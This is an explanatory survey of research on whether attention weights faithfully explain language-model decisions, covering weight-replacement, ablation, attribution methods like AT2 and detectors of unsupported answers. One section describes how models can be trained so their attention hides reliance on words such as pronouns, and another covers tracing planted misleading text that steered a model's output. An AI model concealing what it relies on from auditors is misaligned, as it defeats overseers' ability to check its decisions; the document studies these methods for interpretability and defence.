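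## Experiments that alter attention weights and watch the output

A researcher can stop a model after it has computed its attention weights, replace them, and let the rest of the computation run. If the darkest word in a heatmap (a copy of the text shaded by attention weight) was responsible for the output, moving its weight to other words should change the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that it often doesn't. Their paper started a long debate, which *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys.

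Jain and Wallace mostly studied recurrent classifiers, which work differently from transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state as it goes. Their version, a BiLSTM, reads in both directions and produces one vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task, this amounts to

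ŷ = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α_T s_T)

Here α_t is the attention weight on word t, s_t is the score that the final layer would give to that word's vector alone, and σ turns a score into a probability. Each vector can contain information from the whole text, because the running state has passed through the other words. The weight on the word "waste" therefore applies to a vector that may also reflect the rest of the sentence.

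### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures. The gradient shows how strongly the prediction reacts to a tiny change in a word's input. They calculated it with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

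For the BiLSTMs, the average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08, for posts about baseball, to 0.47, for hospital records of patients without diabetes. The average tau between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. In simpler models, which process each word separately before the attention layer, attention agreed with gradients much more closely, with an average tau between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement in the BiLSTMs comes from the recurrent network, which mixes information from different words before attention weighs them.

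Tau counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. In a hospital record of 2,000 words, two methods could agree completely on the five most important words and still get a low tau because they order the other 1,995 differently. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem, but argue that it should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. But these two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply to the paper, found this part convincing.

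*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five newer importance methods with each other and with attention, using a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets. The five included LIME, which changes the text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one. The newer methods had an average tau of 0.22 with each other, not much higher than their 0.17 with attention, so rejecting attention for low agreement would mean rejecting most of the newer methods too.

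In the BiLSTM, the newer methods correlated more strongly with each other (0.35) than with attention (0.18), much as in the earlier experiments. In DistilBERT, they correlated more strongly with attention (0.16) than with each other (0.09). For this comparison, Neely and colleagues combined DistilBERT's attention weights across layers into one score per word. They conclude that either at most one method is right or several different rankings each capture part of what the model does, and that correlations can't show which.

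That is a good argument against judging one importance method by another. It is weaker against leave-one-out scores, which measure how the prediction changed when a word was removed. Without ties, a tau of 0.3 means that ranking words by attention correctly identifies which of two words has the larger effect in 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting a particular word is a better way to find out what happens without it than looking at its attention weight.

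### Replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in two tests. In the permutation test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times, kept the word vectors fixed, and took the median change in the prediction. In the adversarial test, an optimiser searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap.

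One of their examples is a negative film review. The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive and attended strongly to the word "waste". The optimiser found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of 0.006. A person who saw only the second heatmap might conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of the word "was".

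The formula for ŷ shows how this can happen. Suppose the BiLSTM has encoded the review's hostility in every word's vector, so that each vector has a score between −5 and −4. Any set of weights then gives a probability between 0.007 and 0.018, because a weighted average of the scores must also lie between −5 and −4. Even when the scores differ more, many other sets of weights give the same prediction, for the same reason as in the null-space proof for transformer heads. In a review of 179 words, the average length in this dataset, the weights can normally change in 177 independent directions without affecting the prediction.

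The search didn't always find very different weights that preserved the prediction. Records of patients with diabetes tend to contain a few words that clearly indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction considerably. For records without such words, very different weights produced nearly the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter raise two objections to these tests. First, the attention layer and the rest of the model were trained together, so the model would not have produced the weights that an optimiser inserts. The optimiser also searched separately for each text, which gave it far more freedom than a single trained model has. Second, attention may provide one explanation of a prediction, and the existence of another doesn't make it false.

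The objection about inserted weights is sound if the question is whether a real model could show misleading heatmaps. It matters less if the question is whether the recorded weights were necessary, since any experiment on that has to replace them with something. As for exclusivity, if the heatmap is taken to mean that the model needed to attend to "waste", the alternative weights refute it, but they don't refute the weaker reading that the model did attend to "waste". Jain and Wallace had themselves conceded that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

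### Four tests that keep the model intact

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, on six of the same datasets. They first trained BiLSTMs with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight. On the two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because tests on a model that barely needs learned attention can't show much about whether learned attention explains its outputs. The largest fall was on the diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706.

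Neely and colleagues later repeated this check with DistilBERT. Uniform attention reduced its accuracy from 0.779 to 0.599 on MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but only from 0.890 to 0.879 on film reviews. The early experiments may therefore have found little effect partly because they used easy tasks, such as telling good reviews from bad ones.

In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without interference. It varied little on short film reviews. On records of patients without diabetes, it varied so much that the optimiser's weights were no more unusual than those of a retrained model. This variation also means that the original heatmap was partly a result of chance in training.

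For the third test, they built a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours and averages the results with weights supplied from outside. If the BiLSTM's weights point to informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test used an adversarial model, which they trained to minimise

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how far its predictions differ from those of the ordinary model b, and the second rewards it for using different attention weights. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Unlike the optimiser in the earlier paper, this procedure must find one set of parameters that works for all texts.

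It succeeded to a considerable extent. On long film reviews, one adversarial model had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original attention weights, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average and its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. The divergences were smaller than those the text-by-text search had produced for a similar change in predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the adversarial weights to the simpler network, with these F1 scores:

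| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped more than uniform weights on every dataset, so they contain information about which words are useful. The adversarial weights were much worse, except on the anaemia records. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something that an adversary can't easily imitate.

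However, the simpler network shows only which words are useful to it, and the BiLSTM may have used others. For example, the adversarial model for long film reviews had an F1 score of 0.905, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 using that model's weights at the same λ. The adversarial model evidently got information by a route that its attention weights did not show. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution about using attention to find the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

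### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a more modest claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They did not test whether the weights rank the original words. They set some weights to zero and scaled up the others so that they added up to 1 again. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is removed, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4. Without this rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

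"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers. Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two effects were nearly equal. This supports the common view that larger weights mark the inputs that matter more to the output. But removing the largest weight left the model's decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases, even in models that attended to ten or fewer sentences. One reason may be that a question about sport, for example, often contains several sentences that would each be enough to identify the topic.

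To test the whole ranking, Serrano and Smith removed attention weights, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. They repeated this with the weights ordered randomly, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Attention usually did better than the random order, but often much worse than the gradient. In all sixteen of their models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the texts on which the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

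In models that attended to hundreds of words, the decision often changed only after most of the weights had been removed. The softmax function tends to produce a few large weights and many tiny ones, so a heatmap can suggest that a few words determined the decision even when the model would have reached it from the words with tiny weights alone. A record of only the largest weights could therefore omit vectors that would have been enough to support the decision.

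The results again depended on how much the words had been mixed. Decisions changed much sooner when each vector contained information only from a word and its close neighbours. They changed sooner still in models without any mixing, where attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith did not test transformers, which mix information in every layer and so have more in common with the models that mixed words more. They warn that their criterion would be too crude for a language model, where almost any disturbance might change the next word.

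Researchers now apply a similar operation, called attention knockout, to transformers. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a version for models that answer questions about pictures. It adds minus infinity to chosen attention scores before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero and rescales the rest. The experiment can stop either the user's question or the model's answer from attending to the image. If the model has already copied a detail from the image into the question, blocking attention from the answer to the image won't remove that detail, because text positions can still attend to one another. In the loan file, blocking the final position's attention to "missed" would leave intact any copy of that information at later words.

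### Models that hide what they use

The critics of inserted weights had asked for a model that would produce misleading attention by itself. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easily someone can train one. They chose words that the model should appear to ignore, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

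R = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention weight on the chosen words. The penalty is 2.3λ when a is 0.9 and 0.01λ when a is 0.01. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the words or by using them in a way that the attention weights don't show.

The strictest version for BERT penalised whichever head gave the chosen words the most attention, so an auditor who inspected each head separately would not find high attention to those words either. The table gives accuracy and the attention to those words in that head, with λ = 1 for the penalised model.

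| Task | Accuracy without the chosen words | Ordinary model: accuracy, attention | Penalised model: accuracy, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2%, 99.7% | 97.4%, below 0.001% |
| Gender of the person described | 72.8% | 100%, 99.7% | 99.8%, below 0.0001% |
| Sentiment of a film review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.2%, below 0.001% |
| Admission to graduate school | 68.2% | 74.7%, 28.9% | 75.9%, below 0.01% |

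The clearest evidence comes from the gender task, in which Pruthi and colleagues assigned the labels based on pronouns. BERT could reach only 72.8% accuracy without the pronouns. When trained with a penalty for attending to them, it reached 99.8%, so it must have been using them even though its attention weights suggested otherwise. Two smaller models failed to do the same on film reviews. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and the accuracy of a model that doesn't mix information between words fell to chance.

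Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways a model can still use the pronouns despite the penalty. A BiLSTM can pass information about a pronoun to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. The model without mixing could not pass information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times longer contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original vector, so a log of the weights alone does not show this contribution.

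The researchers also showed heatmaps to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced the model's choice between physician and surgeon. With ordinary attention, the students said yes for 66% of the biographies. With the penalised model, they never said yes, although it also relied on gender. They rated the misleading heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. These figures can't be generalised from only three participants, but a bank's auditor would face a similar problem. If a log shows almost no attention to an applicant's postcode, the model may still have used it. Comparing the decisions with and without the postcode would be a much better test. The penalised models likewise lost accuracy when the chosen words were removed, which showed that they still relied on those words.

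The experiments establish that a developer can produce such a model on purpose. They don't show how often ordinary training produces one by accident.

### Shifting attention in language models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended these experiments to models that write text from left to right. Their starting point was the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relay stations that carry information across a sentence. If so, more attention to them might help a model to use earlier text. They added a constant δ to the attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers:

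softmax(QKᵀ / √d + B)

B is δ for these tokens and 0 for all others. The highest setting, δ = 2, multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights. Average attention to these tokens at a distance of five tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

Dangal and Shakya found that the extra attention did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. It made LLaMA-3.2-3B worse by up to 5 percentage points. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse from 40 to 90, so the net effect was about zero. They conclude that average attention describes a computation but does not control it, and that these small words contribute through the information in their vectors.

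The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and each LLaMA result rests on two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention had shifted at a distance of five tokens but made no such check at 40 to 90 tokens, where the missing benefits matter most for their argument. Changing every head in the same way could also help some heads and harm others. More seriously, they report the effects as changes in "degradation", which the paper defines as the decline of attention with distance. They give no separate measure of the model's predictions for this experiment, so it is unclear how far, if at all, the figures describe the model's behaviour.

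A second experiment was meant to confirm the result. The models had to choose a name from an earlier sentence over three other names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention had declined less in OPT-1.3B, by 82% compared with 90%, so its better score is what one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya say the scores contradict what one would predict from attention. Both models also improved with distance while their average attention fell. This is stronger evidence against a role for attention, but it is hard to interpret because the longer texts also changed the spacing between the names.

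Interventions on selected heads can have clear effects. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines how persuasive text changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The experiment copies the output of an early attention layer from one run into another, which shifts the answer, and records how the attention patterns of a few later "decision heads" change in response. One test then inserts only those changed patterns into an untouched run, while another repeats the copying but holds the patterns at their original values. In both tests, the patterns accounted for a substantial part of the effect. The model produced these weights itself in response to a change in an earlier layer, so the earlier objection to weights from an outside optimiser applies much less here. The contrast with the uniform bias also suggests that averages over all heads can hide the few whose attention matters.

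*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses several methods, including attention interventions, to rank earlier pieces of a model's written reasoning by their influence on a later piece. It checks each ranking by removing the top pieces and measuring how much less probable the later piece becomes. The main results for attention come from whichever part of the network worked best on the school mathematics problems in the test. Someone investigating a single complaint would have to choose the part in advance, using other cases.

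### Applying the method to one decision

Suppose the investigator finds a head in the loan model that gives "missed" a weight of 0.67. She sets the weight to zero and lets the softmax rescale the others, and the logit of "decline" stays at 5.0. So this weight was not necessary for the output, and a heatmap with no emphasis on "missed" would fit the same output. But the missed payments may still have caused the decision, because another head may have carried the same information, or this head may have received a copy of it from a later word.

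If the logit falls to 3.5 instead, the weight did matter in this run. The investigator still can't be sure that the word "missed" mattered, because the vector at that position may also contain the lender's name. She would have to change the text to find out, but that alters queries, keys and values throughout the model, so it can't isolate the contribution of one head. Kadem and Zheng therefore see attention pictures as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions.

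A log of attention weights isn't enough to run either experiment. Replacing one weight and recomputing the logit also requires the vectors the head was combining and the parameters of every later layer.

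## Studies that use attention records to predict which inputs mattered

An investigator with only a log of attention weights may still be able to predict what the model would have done without a particular passage. The predictions are poor when the log averages the weights over all heads, but much better when it records each head separately and someone has already measured, on other texts, how informative each head is.

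### Why a large weight can have little effect

Language models often give the first token of a text a large share of their attention, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They attribute the pattern to the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is available to every later position. The model's predictions became much worse when the software dropped the first few tokens from memory, and recovered when it kept four of them or replaced them with four line breaks. The model therefore needs tokens in those positions but hardly uses their content. In the loan file, the first token could receive 60% of the final position's attention without containing anything about the applicant.

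The value vector at an attention sink tends to be short, so even a large weight adds little to the residual stream. One of Pruthi and colleagues' models relied on a tiny weight on a long value vector. In deeper layers, each position also contains information from other positions, which makes it harder to tell from attention weights which inputs mattered.

### Rollout and norm-weighted attention

Two methods from 2020 each tried to correct one of these problems. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, deals with mixing. It follows attention backwards through the layers to the original tokens:

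Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

Rₗ = Âₗ Rₗ₋₁

Aₗ contains the attention weights of layer l, averaged over heads. The identity matrix I represents the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. R starts as I. After the last layer, each row of R corresponds to one position and shows how much of each input token has supposedly reached it.

Suppose a model with two layers reads three tokens, "missed", "payments" and "Decision". In the first layer, "payments" gives 0.8 of its attention to "missed" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, "Decision" gives 0.9 to "payments", 0.1 to itself and practically nothing to "missed". After the first layer, rollout's row for "payments" is (0.4, 0.6, 0). The second layer combines 0.45 of that row with 0.55 of the row for "Decision", which gives (0.18, 0.27, 0.55). Rollout therefore assigns "missed"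 a share of 0.18, although "Decision" barely attended to it in the second layer.

Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout matched ablation scores and gradients more closely than raw attention did. However, rollout starts by averaging attention over heads, assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally, and ignores value vectors and MLPs.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, dealt with short vectors instead. They measured the length of what a head actually adds:

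‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector the head would add if it put all its weight on j. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.09. If "missed" has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 4, it contributes 0.4. In BERT, separator markers received heavy attention but contributed little by this measure. But length doesn't show direction, so a long vector may have no effect on the logit of "decline", and two long vectors may cancel each other.

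### The case for gradients

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should repair attention. Most participants in the 2019 debate wanted to know which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, and researchers had already designed saliency methods for that purpose. Saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight belongs to one point along the way. Critics had been testing attention by comparing it with gradients, so Bastings and Filippova asked why they didn't use the gradients instead. Computing gradients requires one line of code, one forward pass and one backward pass.

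They point out that the gradient of the output f measures only sensitivity. Multiplying it by the input vector xᵢ gives a measure of saliency, an estimate of what the input contributed:

∇ᵢf · xᵢ

This estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the logit of "decline" rises by 1 for each of the first two missed payments and then stops rising. For an applicant with four missed payments, the gradient is zero, and so is the product. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over the path from no missed payments to four. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by 4 gives 2, the amount the missed payments added to the logit.

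Bastings and Filippova's argument is convincing for the user they have in mind, a developer with access to the model. They also concede that a list of token weights explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. The comparison changes for record-keeping, though, because logs of attention weights or ordinary activations don't contain gradients. An operator would have to do extra computation during each run to get them, or an investigator would need the model and the input, and could then delete passages directly.

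### Learning how informative each head is

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, returned to attention weights because they take little compute to obtain. They noticed that heads differ greatly in usefulness, so an average over heads mixes the good ones with all the others. In their example, a small open model called Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a player's shortest field goal from a report of an American football match. One head in layer 19 attends to the three distances that appear in the answer, while two heads in other layers attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. *RCStat* (2025) found a similar contrast within a single layer, where one head focused on the tokens of the correct number and another spread its attention over mostly irrelevant tokens.

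Their method, AT2 (short for Attribution with Attention), keeps the heads apart. For a passage s and an output Y, it adds up the attention that one head gives to the tokens of s, and averages this total over the tokens of Y:

aₗₕ(s) = (1/|Y|) Σⱼ Σᵢ Aₗₕ(j, i)

The first sum runs over the output tokens j and the second over the tokens i in the passage. The passage's score is then a weighted sum over all layers l and heads h:

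score(s) = Σ θₗₕ aₗₕ(s)

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients θ. To find them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran the model 32 times on each, hiding each input token under study with a probability of one half by blocking all attention to it. Each run gave a new probability for the original output. They then adjusted the coefficients to make the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of these probabilities. All coefficients start out equal, so training begins from a plain average.

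In the earlier example of a layer with two heads, only the first head affected the logit of "decline". With coefficients of 1 for that head and 0 for the other, "missed" gets a score of 0.9 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, whereas the average was the same for both runs.

But in the second run "repaid" has the highest score, 0.9, even though hiding it would raise the layer's contribution to "decline" from −0.8 to +1. A head's single coefficient can't be positive for one word and negative for another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 will probably attend to text that is relevant to either, whichever word it produces. So in a loan case, evidence in the applicant's favour could appear among the reasons for rejecting him.

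### Measuring the predictions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attributions by two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the output when the k highest-scoring passages are missing:

log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the top k)

If removing five passages lowers the probability of "decline" from 0.62 to 0.31, the natural log of the probability drops by 0.69. A larger drop means the passages the method selected matter more to the output.

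The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores together. The researcher hides many random sets of passages, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the passages that remain, and compares the predictions with the actual probabilities using a rank correlation. Suppose the credit report has a score of 2, the bank statements 1 and the employer's letter 0. If only one of them remains, the prediction is that document's score. If the actual probabilities of "decline" are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the order is right and the LDS is 1. It would still be 1 if they were 0.5, 0.49 and 0.48. A high LDS therefore means that a method ranks deletions correctly, but not that it can predict whether a deletion would have reversed the decision.

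Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles and answered questions from supplied documents, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. A version of Qwen-7B that writes out its reasoning answered questions about short texts and world opinion, and the researchers used AT2 to identify which parts of that reasoning influenced the final answer. On both measures, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did very poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

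In a practical test, the researchers kept only the passages of a question-answering prompt that AT2 scored highest, then asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when they chose passages by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per question. This suggests that AT2 found passages the model needed, although the dataset is well suited to pruning because most of its passages are distractors.

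Training takes roughly 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring an output takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights from saved activations because FlashAttention didn't store them. Separate ablations need at least 32 forward passes per output for similar quality, so training saves computation overall only after about 2,000 outputs. For an investigator with one complaint and access to the model, the 32 passes are the better choice because they test the actual decision instead of relying on a prediction.

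### Totals per head and passage

AT2 needs very little data to score a stored run. If an operator divides the loan file into 50 passages and stores one total per head for each passage, at 2 bytes per number, the record for the word "decline" is about 100 KB. AT2 can't use the 100 MB of averaged weights. The smaller record is more useful because it stores each head's totals separately and leaves out attention between positions that have no part in the output.

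Totaling attention by passage works only if the operator has chosen suitable passages beforehand. A single total for a credit report can't be divided later between the missed payments and the rest of the page, so it is better to record a total for each line, since these can always be added together. A long answer likewise needs separate totals for each sentence or, better, each token.

The coefficients must also come from the model they are applied to. Head 4 in layer 19 of one model doesn't correspond to head 4 in layer 19 of another, and the distribution of large coefficients across layers also varies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found them mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in the other two models, so a recorder can't safely skip the same layers in every model. After fine-tuning, the operator should repeat the calibration, or at least check the LDS on new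 ablations. This check could also expose a model trained to produce misleading attention records, because the predictions from attention would no longer match the effects of deleting text.

### Extending the method to images

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that reason about images. Their system groups similar image patches into 16 to 128 regions, such as an object or a block of text. It averages each head's attention to a region over one step of the model's written reasoning, then applies a linear formula to these averages to predict the effect of hiding the region. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each and took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

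These are the averages over five kinds of task, with the range across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | about 0.01 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | about 0.02 |
| AttnLRP, a gradient-based method | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | about 0.02 |

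Random scores reach an LDS of about 0.3, probably because they are all positive, so their sum still grows with the number of visible regions. Averaged attention does only slightly better than this. A top-5 drop of 1 means the probability of the text falls to 37% of its original value, while a drop of 0.3 leaves it at 74%. Learning one number per head therefore makes a large difference and adds almost no computation.

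The advantage shrinks when a formula is used on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on. Kang and colleagues trained separate formulas on mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. The LDS was 0.70–0.74 on the same kind of task and 0.53–0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture of tasks removed the loss. This fits the earlier study, where general training data also included several kinds of task and gave good results. An operator should therefore calibrate on a broad sample that includes the actual use.

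The formula was trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly. The match between predicted and actual effects stayed stable when the model was heading for a correct answer, but got worse after about 20% of the reasoning when it was heading for a wrong one. This is a problem for investigators, who mostly look at runs that went wrong.

### Detecting unsupported answers

A less ambitious use of attention records is to flag answers that the supplied text doesn't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Lookback Lens* with one ratio per head:

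attention to the context / (attention to the context + attention to newly written text)

Chuang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's attention whether a passage of its answer is unsupported. For each attention head, they calculated the average attention per context token and divided it by the sum of that average and the average per token of the answer so far. A head that gives each context token 0.002 on average and each answer token 0.006 therefore has a ratio of 0.25. The classifier, which uses the ratios of all heads, was about as effective as a detector that used the model's full hidden states. A classifier trained on a model with 7 billion parameters also worked on a related one with 13 billion. Using the classifier to choose between possible continuations reduced unsupported statements by 9.6% in one summarisation task.

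The ratio doesn't depend on which part of the context a head attends to, so a summary could draw heavily on the wrong paragraph and still look well grounded. A low ratio is a reason to check an answer, but a normal ratio doesn't show that the answer is correct.

Kang and colleagues tracked predicted effects throughout a model's reasoning about an image instead of taking a single ratio. The model tended to shift between regions more in failed attempts than in successful ones. After 30% of the reasoning, a measure of this shifting was higher for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen success in 69% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They could also distinguish two kinds of failure. When a model reported an object that wasn't in the picture, it had typically focused on one region throughout, and when it made a reasoning error, its attention kept moving. The signal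 might help decide which runs to record in full, but it is far too weak to establish that a particular answer was wrong.

### Tracing an output to a passage

Security researchers need to find misleading text that someone planted in one of the many documents a model read, after the model has produced the output that person wanted. *TracLLM* (2025) searches for it by ablation. To reduce the number of model runs, it works through a long context step by step and discards the parts that seem irrelevant.

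Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that averaging the attention weights of all the tokens in a passage works badly, partly because only a few tokens in an influential passage carry much weight. If two of its 100 tokens have a weight of 0.2 and the rest almost none, the average is about 0.004. A harmless passage of ten tokens with a weight of 0.01 each has a higher average, 0.01. AttnTrace therefore averages only the largest weights in each passage. Using the top two in this example, the influential passage scores 0.2 and the harmless one 0.01.

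The other reason is that when several passages would each produce the same output, the model's attention spreads over all of them, and none stands out. AttnTrace draws random subsets of the passages, runs the model on each subset and averages the results. Many subsets contain only one of these passages, which then receives the attention it would otherwise have shared.

On a question-answering dataset with planted texts, 95% of the passages AttnTrace identified were planted, and it found 95% of all planted passages. TracLLM scored 80% on both measures. AttnTrace took about ten seconds per case and TracLLM more than a hundred. This is valuable evidence because the researchers knew where the planted texts were and didn't have to rely on ablation to establish the right answer. However, the test covers a favourable situation in which a few passages are responsible for the output, whereas a loan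 decision may depend on dozens of ordinary facts.

Wang and colleagues also report that AT2 did less well in their tests. They suggest that attention had spread over competing passages or that the useful heads differ between tasks. Kang and colleagues measured losses between kinds of task, which makes the second explanation plausible. An operator may have to calibrate separately for planted text.

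AttnTrace can't work from a compact log. A total for each passage doesn't show the passage's largest weights, although a recorder could store those too. The random subsets require new runs, so the investigator needs the text and a model. Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model when the original is unavailable. This may locate a suspicious passage, since different models may well be misled by the same text. However, the weights would describe the substitute rather than the model that produced the output.

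### When deleting text misleads

AT2 is trained on ablation results, and top-k drop and LDS also use ablation as their standard, so any fault in ablation affects all of these results. Bastings and Filippova, like Madsen and colleagues, worry that a model may react to the unnatural gap rather than to the missing word. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on masked text to avoid this problem. They report that its average benchmark score comes within about 10% of that of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A bank could give its existing model similar training afterwards, but the retrained model would no longer be the one that rejected the applicant.

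Some researchers instead set each word's embedding to zero with a probability that falls as its attribution score rises, then measure how much of the original output remains. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favors methods that give high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients got 0.089, simply because random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18.

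Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that the expected share of surviving words is the same for every method. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36. In the corrected test, every method beat random scores on average when the high-scoring words were kept. When those words were removed, attention from the last layer did about as well as random scores, with 0.768 against 0.779 in one model and 0.507 against 0.499 in the other. Most methods beat random scores only if more than half of the text survived. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. Their test still uses zeroed embeddings, which are unnatural inputs.

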